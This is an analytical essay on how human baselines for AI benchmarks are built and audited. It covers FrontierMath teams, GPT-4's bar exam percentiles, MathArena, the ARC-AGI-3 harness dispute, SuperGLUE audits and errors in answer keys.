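Between them, the five teams solved 40 of the 79 problems (50.6%). Gemini-3-Pro solved 48 (60.8%) with one attempt at each problem, and was the only model tested to beat the teams' combined score. Several models beat the best single team, and Gemini's lead over each individual team was larger than its ten-point lead over all five combined.

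The choice of problems also favored people over models. Problems from the main submission system entered the benchmark only if certain open-weight models had failed them. This directly lowers those models' scores, and probably the scores of other models with similar weaknesses. No similar filter selected problems that people find hard.

However, the teams had even less time per problem than those at the FrontierMath competition. Five people working for 4.5 hours have about 17 person-minutes for each of 79 problems, while contributors often needed a day or more to write one of the hardest. People tended to skip long problems full of notation, even when these were not especially difficult, whereas models put similar effort into long and short ones. Part of the difference in scores therefore comes from which problems people chose to attempt.

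The PhD researchers scored below the best undergraduates. Soohak argues that a short, broad test suits people trained for contests, while researchers know a great deal about a narrow area and are used to working slowly. That is plausible, but one team of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that "Contest training, not research experience, drives performance". The team with two IMO gold medalists also lost to a team whose best IMO medal was a silver. The gold medalists' team worked on many problems in parallel, while the winners divided up the problems and checked each other's answers. Participants also seemed more engaged when they shared a room than when they worked in isolation. Five teams are too few to separate the effects of training, teamwork and setting.

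Whatever the cause, a panel of only PhD researchers would have scored lower, although most readers would have considered it more expert.

### Internet allowed, AI forbidden

Both competitions allowed internet search because mathematicians normally look things up, and a ban would have made the contests partly a test of memory. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also treats web search as valid for models, because the problems are not public and a search can turn up useful papers but not the answers.

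The rule has become hard to follow now that an ordinary search can return an AI-written answer. Someone who looks up a theorem, or types in part of a problem to find related papers, may read one by accident. They can't forget it afterwards, and they may not realize that a language model wrote it.

Soohak asks participants to avoid AI search features, so they would have to recognize these features and work out how to turn them off during a timed test. Staff can't easily check whether participants comply, because someone reading a generated answer looks the same as someone reading ordinary search results. Browsing records don't show the difference either, since both appear on one page with one address. Some other permitted tools raise similar difficulties. For example, many code editors can suggest whole blocks of code as the user types.

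In March 2025, a team would have gained little by using AI against the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models that spring, solved the same five competition problems as o4-mini in Epoch's preliminary tests. A team that copied all its answers from Gemini would have scored 22%, barely above the average. Today, a team using the best available model would probably solve nearly every problem, and one such team among the eight would raise the any-solver score from 35% to nearly 100%.

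A practical alternative is to block general web search and allow only approved sites, such as archives of research papers and software documentation. Researchers could also provide all the materials offline. Epoch AI already does this for models, which attempt the Erdős problems without internet access but with a stored collection of mathematics papers and a computer algebra system. Human experts could use the same collection, but they would need time to practice with it before the test because they might be slow to find things in an unfamiliar library.

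### Specialists and skilled outsiders

Highly educated people can still do badly outside their own field. The clearest early demonstration came from *GPQA* (2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues tested each question on people who had or were pursuing a PhD in its field, and on similarly skilled people from other fields. The specialists got about 65% right. The outsiders got about 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

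GPQA is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the questions, where specialists average about 70%. But the 2023 results still show how much a human score can rise when people answer only questions in their strongest subject, as the VisReason volunteers did. If GPQA's three subjects were equally common, a physicist who scored 65% in physics and 34% in the other two would average only about 44% on the whole test.

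Both 65% and 44% are legitimate baselines. The 65% figure represents a group of specialists who divide the work, as an employer with several departments can do, while the 44% figure represents a single person, the more natural comparison for a single model. The FrontierMath teams lacked some of the specialists they needed, so their average falls between the scores of specialists and talented outsiders.

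### What an exam percentile means

Professional exams have tested far more people than any benchmark team could afford to. Candidates sit the same paper under supervision, and they try hard because their careers may depend on the result. Researchers can use exam records without recruiting anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues did this when they estimated expert accuracy on MMLU from the scores of strong exam candidates.

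Exam candidates have chosen to take the exam, usually after months of preparation, and some have failed it before. They are therefore not a random sample of a profession or of the public. A percentile is the share of these candidates who scored lower, so it can change a great deal when the group changes.

In the best-known example, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4, a model now far out of date, had scored around the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of this rank. OpenAI had not cited one, and the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The closest match was a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 out of 400 at the 90th percentile. GPT-4's reported score was 298.

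February candidates are an unusually weak group, because most failed the exam the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
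| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figure comes from another Illinois chart, but Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

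To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. If *F* percent of candidates fail, a passing score at percentile *P* among all candidates is at percentile 100 × (*P* − *F*) / (100 − *F*) among those who pass. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, so GPT-4 falls from the 62nd percentile to about the 45th (100 × (62 − 31) / (100 − 31)). The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which matches the paper's estimate for a score of 300.

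The same 298 points can therefore put GPT-4 in the top tenth or slightly below the middle, depending on the comparison group. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favoring first-time candidates or, for a comparison with actual lawyers, people who passed. Both are better choices than the February group. But even the people who passed took the exam after months of study. A lawyer with ten years of practice might well do worse without studying for it again, so the 45th percentile does not show that GPT-4 knew less law than the typical lawyer.

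According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first calculated the percentile rejected Martínez's conclusion. The drop from the 90th to the 68th percentile is the strongest part of Martínez's argument because it depends only on replacing a February chart with a July one. The lower estimates also depend on the shape of the bell curve and on figures from different states.

Human exam records are a reliable baseline only if the model's answers are marked in the same way. Half of the bar exam consists of essays, which specially trained official examiners mark blind using detailed guidelines. Lawyers from the research team marked GPT-4's essays. They reported no such training and compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland. Those samples came from candidates who had passed, but their exact marks are unknown. Martínez therefore considers GPT-4's essay score unreliable.

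When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% originally. Its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question to 79.5% with more detailed instructions and worked examples. That difference raised its multiple-choice rank among first-time candidates from the 64th percentile to the 87th.

### Using contest results

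Mathematics contests regularly supply new and difficult problems, which most exams do not. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, tests models on contests as soon as possible after they take place. A model released before a contest cannot have learned the answers in training. The human contestants were also seeing the problems for the first time, so the comparison is fairer than on an old benchmark whose answers are widely available online.

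The first version of MathArena compared models with the top 1% of participants in three contests from early 2025. These were the AIME, which is a qualifying round for the US national olympiad, and two university-run tournaments, HMMT and SMT. Human results for a fourth contest, BRUMO, were not available. Each model attempted every problem four times, and its score was the average.

| Test taker | AIME | HMMT | SMT |
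|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of human participants | 84.4% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| o3 (high) | 89.2% | 77.5% | 87.7% |
| o4-mini (high) | 91.7% | 82.5% | 88.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 84.9% |

These models are old, and the scores matter now mainly for how MathArena chose its human comparison. The top 1% refers to a different group in each contest. People qualify for the AIME by doing well in earlier rounds, so its top 1% comes from an already selected group. Without knowing how strong the HMMT and SMT entrants were, we cannot tell whether 66.8% on HMMT reflects harder problems or weaker participants. A model that beats all three figures has beaten very good contestants, but the figures are not top-1% scores for students in general, let alone for the public.

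The human scores are also ambiguous. "Top 1%" could mean the lowest score in that group or the group's average. The AIME has 15 problems with no partial credit, so nobody can score exactly 84.4%. The figure is therefore more likely to be an average, which would be higher than the score needed to get into the top 1%.

Contests also have few problems, so small leads are weak evidence of a real difference. *MathArena* estimates the uncertainty of a score *p* on *N* problems from the variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For o3 on the 30 AIME problems, this gives a standard error of about 5.7 points, larger than o3's 4.8-point lead over the top contestants. Its 10.7-point lead on the 53 SMT problems is much more convincing because it is more than twice the standard error of 4.5 points.

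Contests that require written proofs are harder to use because people have to mark the answers. *MathArena* included the 2025 US national olympiad, where the best models at the time scored below 25%. *Soohak* notes that models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contest organizers usually do not publish their marking schemes, so *MathArena* had experts write one that resembled the official scheme as closely as possible. Two judges then marked each solution without knowing which model had produced it. This is much closer to official practice than the marking of GPT-4's bar exam essays. But the contestants' solutions were not marked this way, so a difference of a few points between a model and a contestant could come from the marking alone. Having the same judges mark a few contestants' solutions, mixed in with the models', would show how large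 that effect is.

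## What people and models are told and allowed to use

Two test takers who answer the same question under the same marking scheme can still face different tasks if one knows more about what to do. For example, GPT-4's bar exam results improved when Martínez added detailed instructions and worked examples. Such help can also change people's scores, so a gap between people and a model may come from differences in the help they received.

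### Six kinds of help

Each kind of help removes part of the work. The table shows what the tile puzzles from the first section still test when each is given.

| Kind of help | Example | What the test still measures |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Fill in the corner to match the pattern" | Finding the pattern and applying it |
| Interface practice | Coloring a few tiles on a blank grid | The same, with less interference from clumsy use of the controls |
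| Worked examples | Three solved puzzles | Finding a new pattern after seeing what patterns tend to look like |
| Hints | "Every pattern is symmetrical" | Applying a known rule |
| Feedback | "Your answer is wrong" | Noticing and correcting mistakes, as well as finding the pattern |
| Repeated attempts | Two more tries | Whether the right answer is among the first few ideas |

Help changes a test most when it reveals the rule. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks that state the rule from tasks in which the solver must infer it. An example of the first kind is adding two binary numbers after reading how binary addition works. In the second kind, the solver might see that "2 #op 3" gives 5 and "7 #op 2" gives 9, and then have to work out "5 #op 4". The arithmetic is easy once the solver realizes that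 "#op" means addition.

Telling the rule to only one of two similar groups can show whether people struggle to find the rule or to apply it. Suppose 60% of people solve a tile puzzle unaided and 90% solve it after hearing the rule. If hearing the rule is as good as discovering it, about two-thirds of people discover it on their own (0.6 ÷ 0.9). The 60% score alone would not distinguish people who never found the rule from people who found it but colored the wrong tile.

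A practice puzzle used to teach the interface is also a worked example. H-ARC's participants solved a simple puzzle before the test, which taught them the controls and showed them what a rule might look like. Asking people to copy a finished grid instead would teach only the controls.

Feedback and extra attempts can raise scores substantially. On H-ARC's harder grid puzzles, a second attempt raised people's score from 47.8% to 60.2%, so they solved about 24% of the puzzles they had first got wrong (12.4 ÷ 52.2). On a third attempt, they solved only about 10% of the remaining puzzles. Participants who got another try also learned that their last answer was wrong, so these figures combine the effects of feedback and an extra attempt. Giving some people two guesses with no feedback in between would separate the two effects.

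### Hints in analogy problems

The psychologists Gick and Holyoak published the classic experiments on hints in 1980 and 1983. Participants read a story about a general attacking a fortress, then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumor with radiation without harming the surrounding tissue. The answer is to aim several weak beams from different angles so that only the tumor receives the full dose. The general in the story similarly splits his army into groups that converge on the fortress. Many participants could apply the story, especially when they received a hint, according to *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025).

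A hint of this kind tells people only that something they have already read might be useful, and adds no medical information. Someone who then solves the problem could probably have applied the idea all along but had not thought to. A test with the hint therefore mostly measures whether people can use the idea, while a test without it also measures whether they notice the connection.

Puranam and colleagues made the task harder by adding a choice between stories. They gave two stories and two business problems to 199 master's students at a business school, and to GPT-4 in 60 separate trials. Each story was useful for one problem and irrelevant to the other. The story about the radiation treatment matched a new supply-chain problem. The other story and problem both involved survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived.

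In the hint condition, people and GPT-4 were told that an analogy might help, but they had to choose the right story and work out how it applied. The researchers marked each solution against a diagram of the reasoning it should contain, and separately asked which story had led to it.

GPT-4 solved the problems more often than the students, but was worse at matching them to the right story. It almost never missed a relevant story, but often used an irrelevant one because of a superficial resemblance. The students seldom misapplied a story but often failed to recognize the right one. GPT-4 would therefore rank above the students on a benchmark that scored only the solutions, but below them if the benchmark scored the choice of story.

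The result is now of interest mainly for its design, because GPT-4 is an old model. GPT-4's 60 trials were repeated runs of one model, so the spread of its answers does not correspond to differences among the 199 students. The students and GPT-4 were given the same stories, but GPT-4's training data very likely included the radiation problem, which is famous. Using a new supply-chain problem as its counterpart reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

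Asking people which story they used can also act as a hint. Anyone who answers that question before attempting another problem knows that the stories matter, even if they are in the group without a hint. Researchers can avoid this by asking only after the last problem.

### Practice before the test

The crowdworkers in Nangia and Bowman's study of GLUE practiced on 20 examples of each task, so their score measures performance after brief training. Measuring how much the training helped would require comparing them with an untrained group.

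The models had far more training than the workers and easily beat them at spotting duplicate questions from Quora. Whether two similar questions count as duplicates is partly a matter of convention, and 20 examples may not be enough to learn Quora's convention. The models' lead on this task could reflect better knowledge of that convention rather than better understanding of English.

Comparisons can also favor people by giving them practice that the models don't get, as the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen has pointed out. A model given a single question with no introduction may fail because it misunderstands the task, as a person might, and a few worked examples could fix the problem in both cases.

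But models can have had practice before the test. Models receive older ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a color. ARC Prize's prompt did not name the test or explain which number meant which color. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still used the right colors in its reasoning, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. A person seeing the same grid of numbers for the first time would not know that 3 meant green.

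### Two views of fairness

One view is that people and models should receive identical information. ARC Prize's testing policy, for example, aims to put both through exactly the same procedure so that neither benefits from extra information, context, strategy or answers.

There is a strong case for testing people and models under identical conditions. If only one side sees worked examples, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from ability or from the examples. Identical conditions also leave researchers less room to favor one side, even by accident. A laboratory that can give its model any help it considers necessary can keep changing the prompt until the model outscores the human participants, who are still using the original instructions. Extra help would also hide how well a person or model can work out what an unfamiliar task requires, which is itself a useful ability.

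The other view is that each side should get what it needs to show its ability. It rests on the distinction between competence (what someone can do) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion), which the psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied to comparisons between people and machines. A mathematician who forgot their glasses may fail an algebra test despite being able to do algebra. Giving everyone the same small print would treat them identically, but their scores would partly measure eyesight.

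On this view, researchers should look for obstacles that affect only people or only models and are unrelated to the ability being tested. People get tired, misread instructions and struggle with unfamiliar controls. Models can run out of space for their answer or lose track of a long conversation. Removing these obstacles may require treating people and models differently, just as a fair eye test uses pictures for children who cannot read.

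It is hard to know when to stop making adjustments, because after any failure someone can claim that one more would have revealed a hidden ability. If the adjustments include advice on how to solve the items, the score also measures the adviser's ability.

### Testing both views on a puzzle

Ma and colleagues test whether models depend on familiar symbols by replacing the symbols in a problem. For example, if A replaces 0 and B replaces 1, the binary sum 01000110 + 00011111 = 01100101 becomes ABAAABBA + AAABBBBB = ABBAABAB. They subtract a model's accuracy on the altered items from its accuracy on the originals. A model that gets 90% of the ordinary sums right and 60% of the lettered ones has a drop of 30 points, which they treat as a sign of memorization.

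The same drop would mean something different for a person. A computer science student who understands binary addition might lose track of a carried digit because strings of A's and B's are hard to read.

If people and the model were given identical information, each would get one paragraph explaining the letters and the rule, then the sums, with no practice. If the model scored 80% and people scored 50%, the result would fairly describe how each did on first exposure, but it would be poor evidence that people are worse at binary addition.

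Under the competence view, people might first practice turning letters into digits and then do the sums with pencil and paper. The model would get enough space to write out its working. The scores would then be better evidence of the ability to add. The practice should cover only the letters, because practicing sums with feedback could teach binary addition to people who had not understood it.

But if the benchmark is meant to measure how well someone copes with new symbols, even practice with the letters removes part of what it tests. Researchers therefore need to decide what they want to claim before choosing the conditions. Giving people and models identical information suits claims about coping with something unfamiliar, while helping with the format suits claims about a particular reasoning skill.

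Researchers can judge a form of help by whether it would let someone without the skill pass the test. Practice reading the letters would not let someone who cannot add pass, but being told the answer to a similar sum might. If the effect is unclear, researchers can give the practice to a randomly chosen half of the participants and report both groups' scores. They can also test models with and without the practice, which means running the test twice.

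### OpenAI's argument about memory

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, led to a dispute about these questions. The prompt gives models little more information than people received. It begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", followed by instructions to reply with an action and a note that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation keeps the games' descriptive names secret because a name could reveal the goal.

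A harness is the software that gives a model the test and controls what it can remember and use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that ARC Prize's harness made its models forget their earlier reasoning. These models write out private reasoning before replying, and the harness discarded it after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

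The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids at once. A person takes about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the public game vc33, so even a model that played as well as a person could lose access to the start of the level before finishing it.

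OpenAI turned on two general settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI gives scores only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

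OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the argument is convincing as a point about comparisons with people. Human participants had no scratch pad, but they could still remember what they had been thinking on earlier moves. Denying both sides a scratch pad therefore affects them very differently if the model has no other way to remember its plans.

### ARC Prize's argument against task-specific help

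ARC Prize was mainly concerned about help designed specifically for its games. If someone builds a harness around the games, a high score may reflect that person's intelligence more than the model's. As an extreme example, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It wants models to be officially tested under conditions like those facing a person who enters the test center for the first time, and argues that a generally intelligent system should not need special help with each new task.

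ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and tested them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of the game. On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

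These two results support that conclusion less than they seem to. tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to at least one new game. The model may have failed bp35 because the game is hard, not because the harness was specific to other games. Only two of 14 people finished bp35, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The 97.1% result also supports OpenAI's side of the argument, since it shows that a score of zero can hide considerable ability.

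A later harness is a clearer example of what ARC Prize wants to exclude. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, compared with 38.3% with better memory alone. The instruction to build and test a program gives the model a strategy that human participants did not receive. Zeng and colleagues also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, whereas people had one run at each game.

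The two sides moved closer after OpenAI published its results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are open to every customer, provided that the settings and cost are clearly reported. He also accepted that models could be harder to compare if companies use different settings.

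It is sensible to let a model keep its own earlier reasoning but not to allow a harness that tells it how to approach the games. Such a harness breaks ARC Prize's rule that nobody should receive extra strategy or answers. Keeping earlier reasoning follows the rule because it gives the model no outside information about the games.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, including preserved reasoning and compaction. In September 2026, ARC Prize published these scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games.

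| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Approximate Standard cost | Approximate Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The best-known comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each harness, and those scores come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum, 45 at high and 60 at medium. The small differences between the adapter scores mean little because ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs.

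Better memory also saved money and time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and was about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the adapter run scored 96.7%. That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game probably explains much of the improvement.

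The title of Constantin's article overstates the case, however, because the model and the harness both mattered. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model alone added about 55 points. Better memory raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games, well below Astra's result.

Constantin is right to criticize the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Decoder's comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% has a similar flaw. Sol's score is from the public games, while Opus 5's is an official score, which ARC Prize takes only from non-public games. ARC Prize's accounts conflict on which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but the ARC Prize testing policy now describes them as harder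 than the semi-private ones. Sol did better on the public games with the same harness, which fits the description in *ARC-AGI-3*.

The adapter seems the better choice for comparisons with people, because people remember what they were trying to do a moment ago. It may give models a slight advantage, since they can keep exact copies of recent grids, while people remember them only roughly. The Standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model performs with a minimal interface and its own notes.

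In this case, the choice of harness doesn't change whether each model scores above or below the average human tester. OpenAI estimates from the published human games that the average tester would score 48% on the public set by the same measure, which rewards using few actions. Sol scores below that with either harness, and Astra scores above it with either, although Astra played different games.

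The dispute also matters less for the strongest models now. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. But its summary table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry and does not name the harness. The GPT-6 entry shows 99.95%, which must come from the adapter, and the table omits the 62.7% that the same model scored with the other harness.

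### What to disclose

A write-up should describe the conditions for people and models side by side, so readers can see any differences. The table does this for ARC-AGI-3.

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Which actions are available, with no advice on how to play | A short prompt to win the game, with the reply format |
| Display | Colored grid on a screen | Grid as text |
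| Worked examples | None, but the first level is easy and teaches the basics | Same |
| Hints | None | None in the Standard harness |
| Tools | No code interpreter or scratch pad | None by default |
| Memory | Whatever the person remembers | Chosen notes (Standard) or preserved reasoning and summaries (Adapter) |
| Attempts | One run per game, with restarts of the current level | One scored run, with no averaging |
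| Limits | Prompt to finish after 20 minutes, stop at 30 | At launch, five times the typical human number of actions on each level |

The exact text matters because small changes in wording can act as hints. ARC Prize Foundation's paper prints the models' prompt word for word but only describes what human participants heard. Researchers should publish the full wording of both, along with any slides, practice items and quiz questions, and any answers staff gave to requests for help. They should also publish the worked examples themselves, since three easy ones can teach very different things from three hard ones.

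Teams should also report how they chose the conditions. If a team tried ten prompts and kept the one with the highest score, it should say so, and it should have chosen the prompt using items outside the test. The same applies if the team rewrote the instructions for people after a pilot study.

For models, "no tools" is too vague if the company's software preserves reasoning or summarizes old messages. The write-up should name the model version, reasoning effort, harness, memory settings and spending limit. It should also include the actual cost, because ARC Prize's policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, but all eight Astra runs in the table above cost more. If outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, the write-up should at least specify when the software kept it and when it deleted it.

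Each headline result should come with the conditions that produced it. ARC Prize's summary states that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but doesn't name the harness. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the figure comes from the adapter run at maximum effort and covers only the levels that Astra completed. Without these details, a reader could easily assume that the 96% came from the run that scored 62.7%.

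## What audits of benchmarks and published baselines have found

Researchers sometimes recheck a published benchmark's human score or answer key. They often find that people and models took different tests, or that some of the official answers are wrong.

### Superhuman scores on SuperGLUE

By early 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. The best models beat it on six of the ten tasks, counting two diagnostic ones. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this showed that models understood language better than people. The models are long out of date, but the faults it found in the human scores could occur on any benchmark.

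On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only part of the test. In the most extreme case, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, they answered 100 of the 3,245 questions. Declerck and colleagues call this mismatch between the human and model test sets the most glaring problem. A random sample shouldn't favor people or models, but a small one makes the human score imprecise. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and with 100 questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94%. The best model's score of 92.4% falls inside that interval, so its lead could be due to chance.

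Scoring rules and pay differed too. Most of the human scores were majority votes, but the 80% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, was an average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD, a reading test, to $23.75 for several other tasks, and nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, another reading test. Models led people by 4.7 points on ReCoRD and 7.8 on MultiRC. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may partly explain these gaps. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with these data because no task had groups on different pay rates.

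Some official answers were wrong. The answer key for one MultiRC question lists "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. People who read carefully lose points on such items, while models trained on many similar examples can learn the patterns in the answer key.

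Nangia and Bowman's earlier study of GLUE provides some evidence of this, as Declerck and colleagues point out. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the gap between people and models widened by more than 3 points on average. Part of that increase is automatic, because the filter removes items that people find hard. But the models' own scores also fell on some tasks, which is strange if the remaining items were clearer. One explanation is that the models had been getting credit on unclear items by matching quirks in the data.

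The auditors' own judgments are also open to dispute. In one item from SuperGLUE's CommitmentBank task, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the answer key marks this as contradicting the claim that they should. Declerck and colleagues object that not believing something is different from believing it false. The distinction is logically correct, but in ordinary English the sentence means that the speaker is against abolition, so the key seems reasonable.

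To see how far people agree on WiC, researchers asked 25 participants at a 2022 conference in Copenhagen to answer six items. The majority disagreed with the answer key on three, and individual answers matched it only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Six items are too few to show how much of WiC is disputable, and the researchers may have picked unusually debatable ones.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding. They say they could not claim the opposite either, because nobody had run a fair comparison.

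### Which faults can be repaired later

An audit can show that a baseline is unsound without showing what score a sound study would have produced. Researchers can correct some faults using existing data. If people answered only 100 questions, researchers can recalculate the model's score on the same 100, as *RAIL* did with its sample. If the individual answers are public, outsiders can also apply a corrected answer key or replace an average with a majority vote. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing individual answers partly for this reason. Publishing them would not make a majority vote possible for WiC, because most of the 300 items people worked on had an answer from only one person.

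Correcting other faults requires a new study. Recalculation can't show what the ReCoRD workers would have scored if they had been paid $20 an hour, or how a different group would have done.

Missing information is easier to establish, but it can leave readers unsure whether there was a fault. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, looked at the papers behind the same SuperGLUE scores. They found that the WiC and ReCoRD papers did not report how many people took the test, and the WiC paper did not explain how they were recruited. Several other papers gave no measure of how much people's scores varied. In a separate case, a claim that a model had beaten people at classifying images relied on a single human annotator.

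The two audits disagree about ReCoRD, since Declerck and colleagues report that 2,257 crowdworkers were hired for it. That number may cover everyone who helped build the dataset rather than those who took the test, but this is a guess.

### How often people agree with the official answers

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) tested the answer keys for 30 random items from each of ten benchmarks that need no specialist knowledge. Eight of the benchmarks cover everyday judgments, such as whether a remark is ironic or an action is morally permissible. The other two test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The 240 participants, recruited through Prolific, each answered the 30 items from one randomly assigned benchmark, giving about 24 answers per item.

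Participants used a 1-to-100 slider to show how strongly they agreed with a statement or with each possible answer. On a yes/no item, they counted as agreeing with the official answer if their slider was on the same side of the midpoint as that answer. When each answer had its own slider, they had to rate the official answer highest.

On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer. On 80 of the 300 items, fewer than half did. For example, most people thought the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was more supportive than unsupportive, but the official label is "unsupportive".

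A panel voting by majority would therefore match the key on only about 73% of the items. The figure may be slightly higher, because an answer can win with less than half the votes when there are three or four options. A model with a perfect score would disagree with most people on up to a quarter of the items, so it is hard to describe that score as human-like common sense.

Low agreement doesn't always mean the key is wrong. Moral questions may have no single right answer, and some participants were probably careless. The sliders can also exaggerate disagreement. One item asks why Jan searched the house for a robber and gives three options: to be safe, because she was afraid of criminals, and to be secure. Most participants rated all three highly likely, so a tiny difference between sliders could decide whether someone agreed with the key.

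A later version of the paper covers nine benchmarks and reports agreement for each, ranging from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on recognizing supportive language. The 45% is better than chance, because the task has three options and random answers would agree about 33% of the time. Ying and colleagues describe it as below chance because they compare it with a chance level of 50%.

They recommend comparing models with the full spread of people's answers instead of a single official answer. That makes sense for irony or moral judgment, where the aim is to test whether a model responds as people do. It would be a poor way to mark arithmetic, because many people can make the same mistake. In the later version, they accept that tests of research-level mathematics may need different criteria.

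### Why 100% can be the wrong ceiling

Errors in the answer key limit how well even a perfect test taker can do. Suppose 10 of the 200 tile puzzles have a wrong official answer, and another 20 have two equally good answers, only one of which counts. Someone who never makes a mistake gets the 170 sound puzzles right, misses the 10 with a wrong official answer, and matches the key on about half of the other 20. The expected score is 180 out of 200, or 90%.

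More generally, if a share *w* of the items have wrong answers, a share *q* have disputed answers, and a careful person picks the accepted answer to a disputed item with probability *g*, the ceiling is 1 − *w* − *q*(1 − *g*). In this case, the ceiling is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.90.

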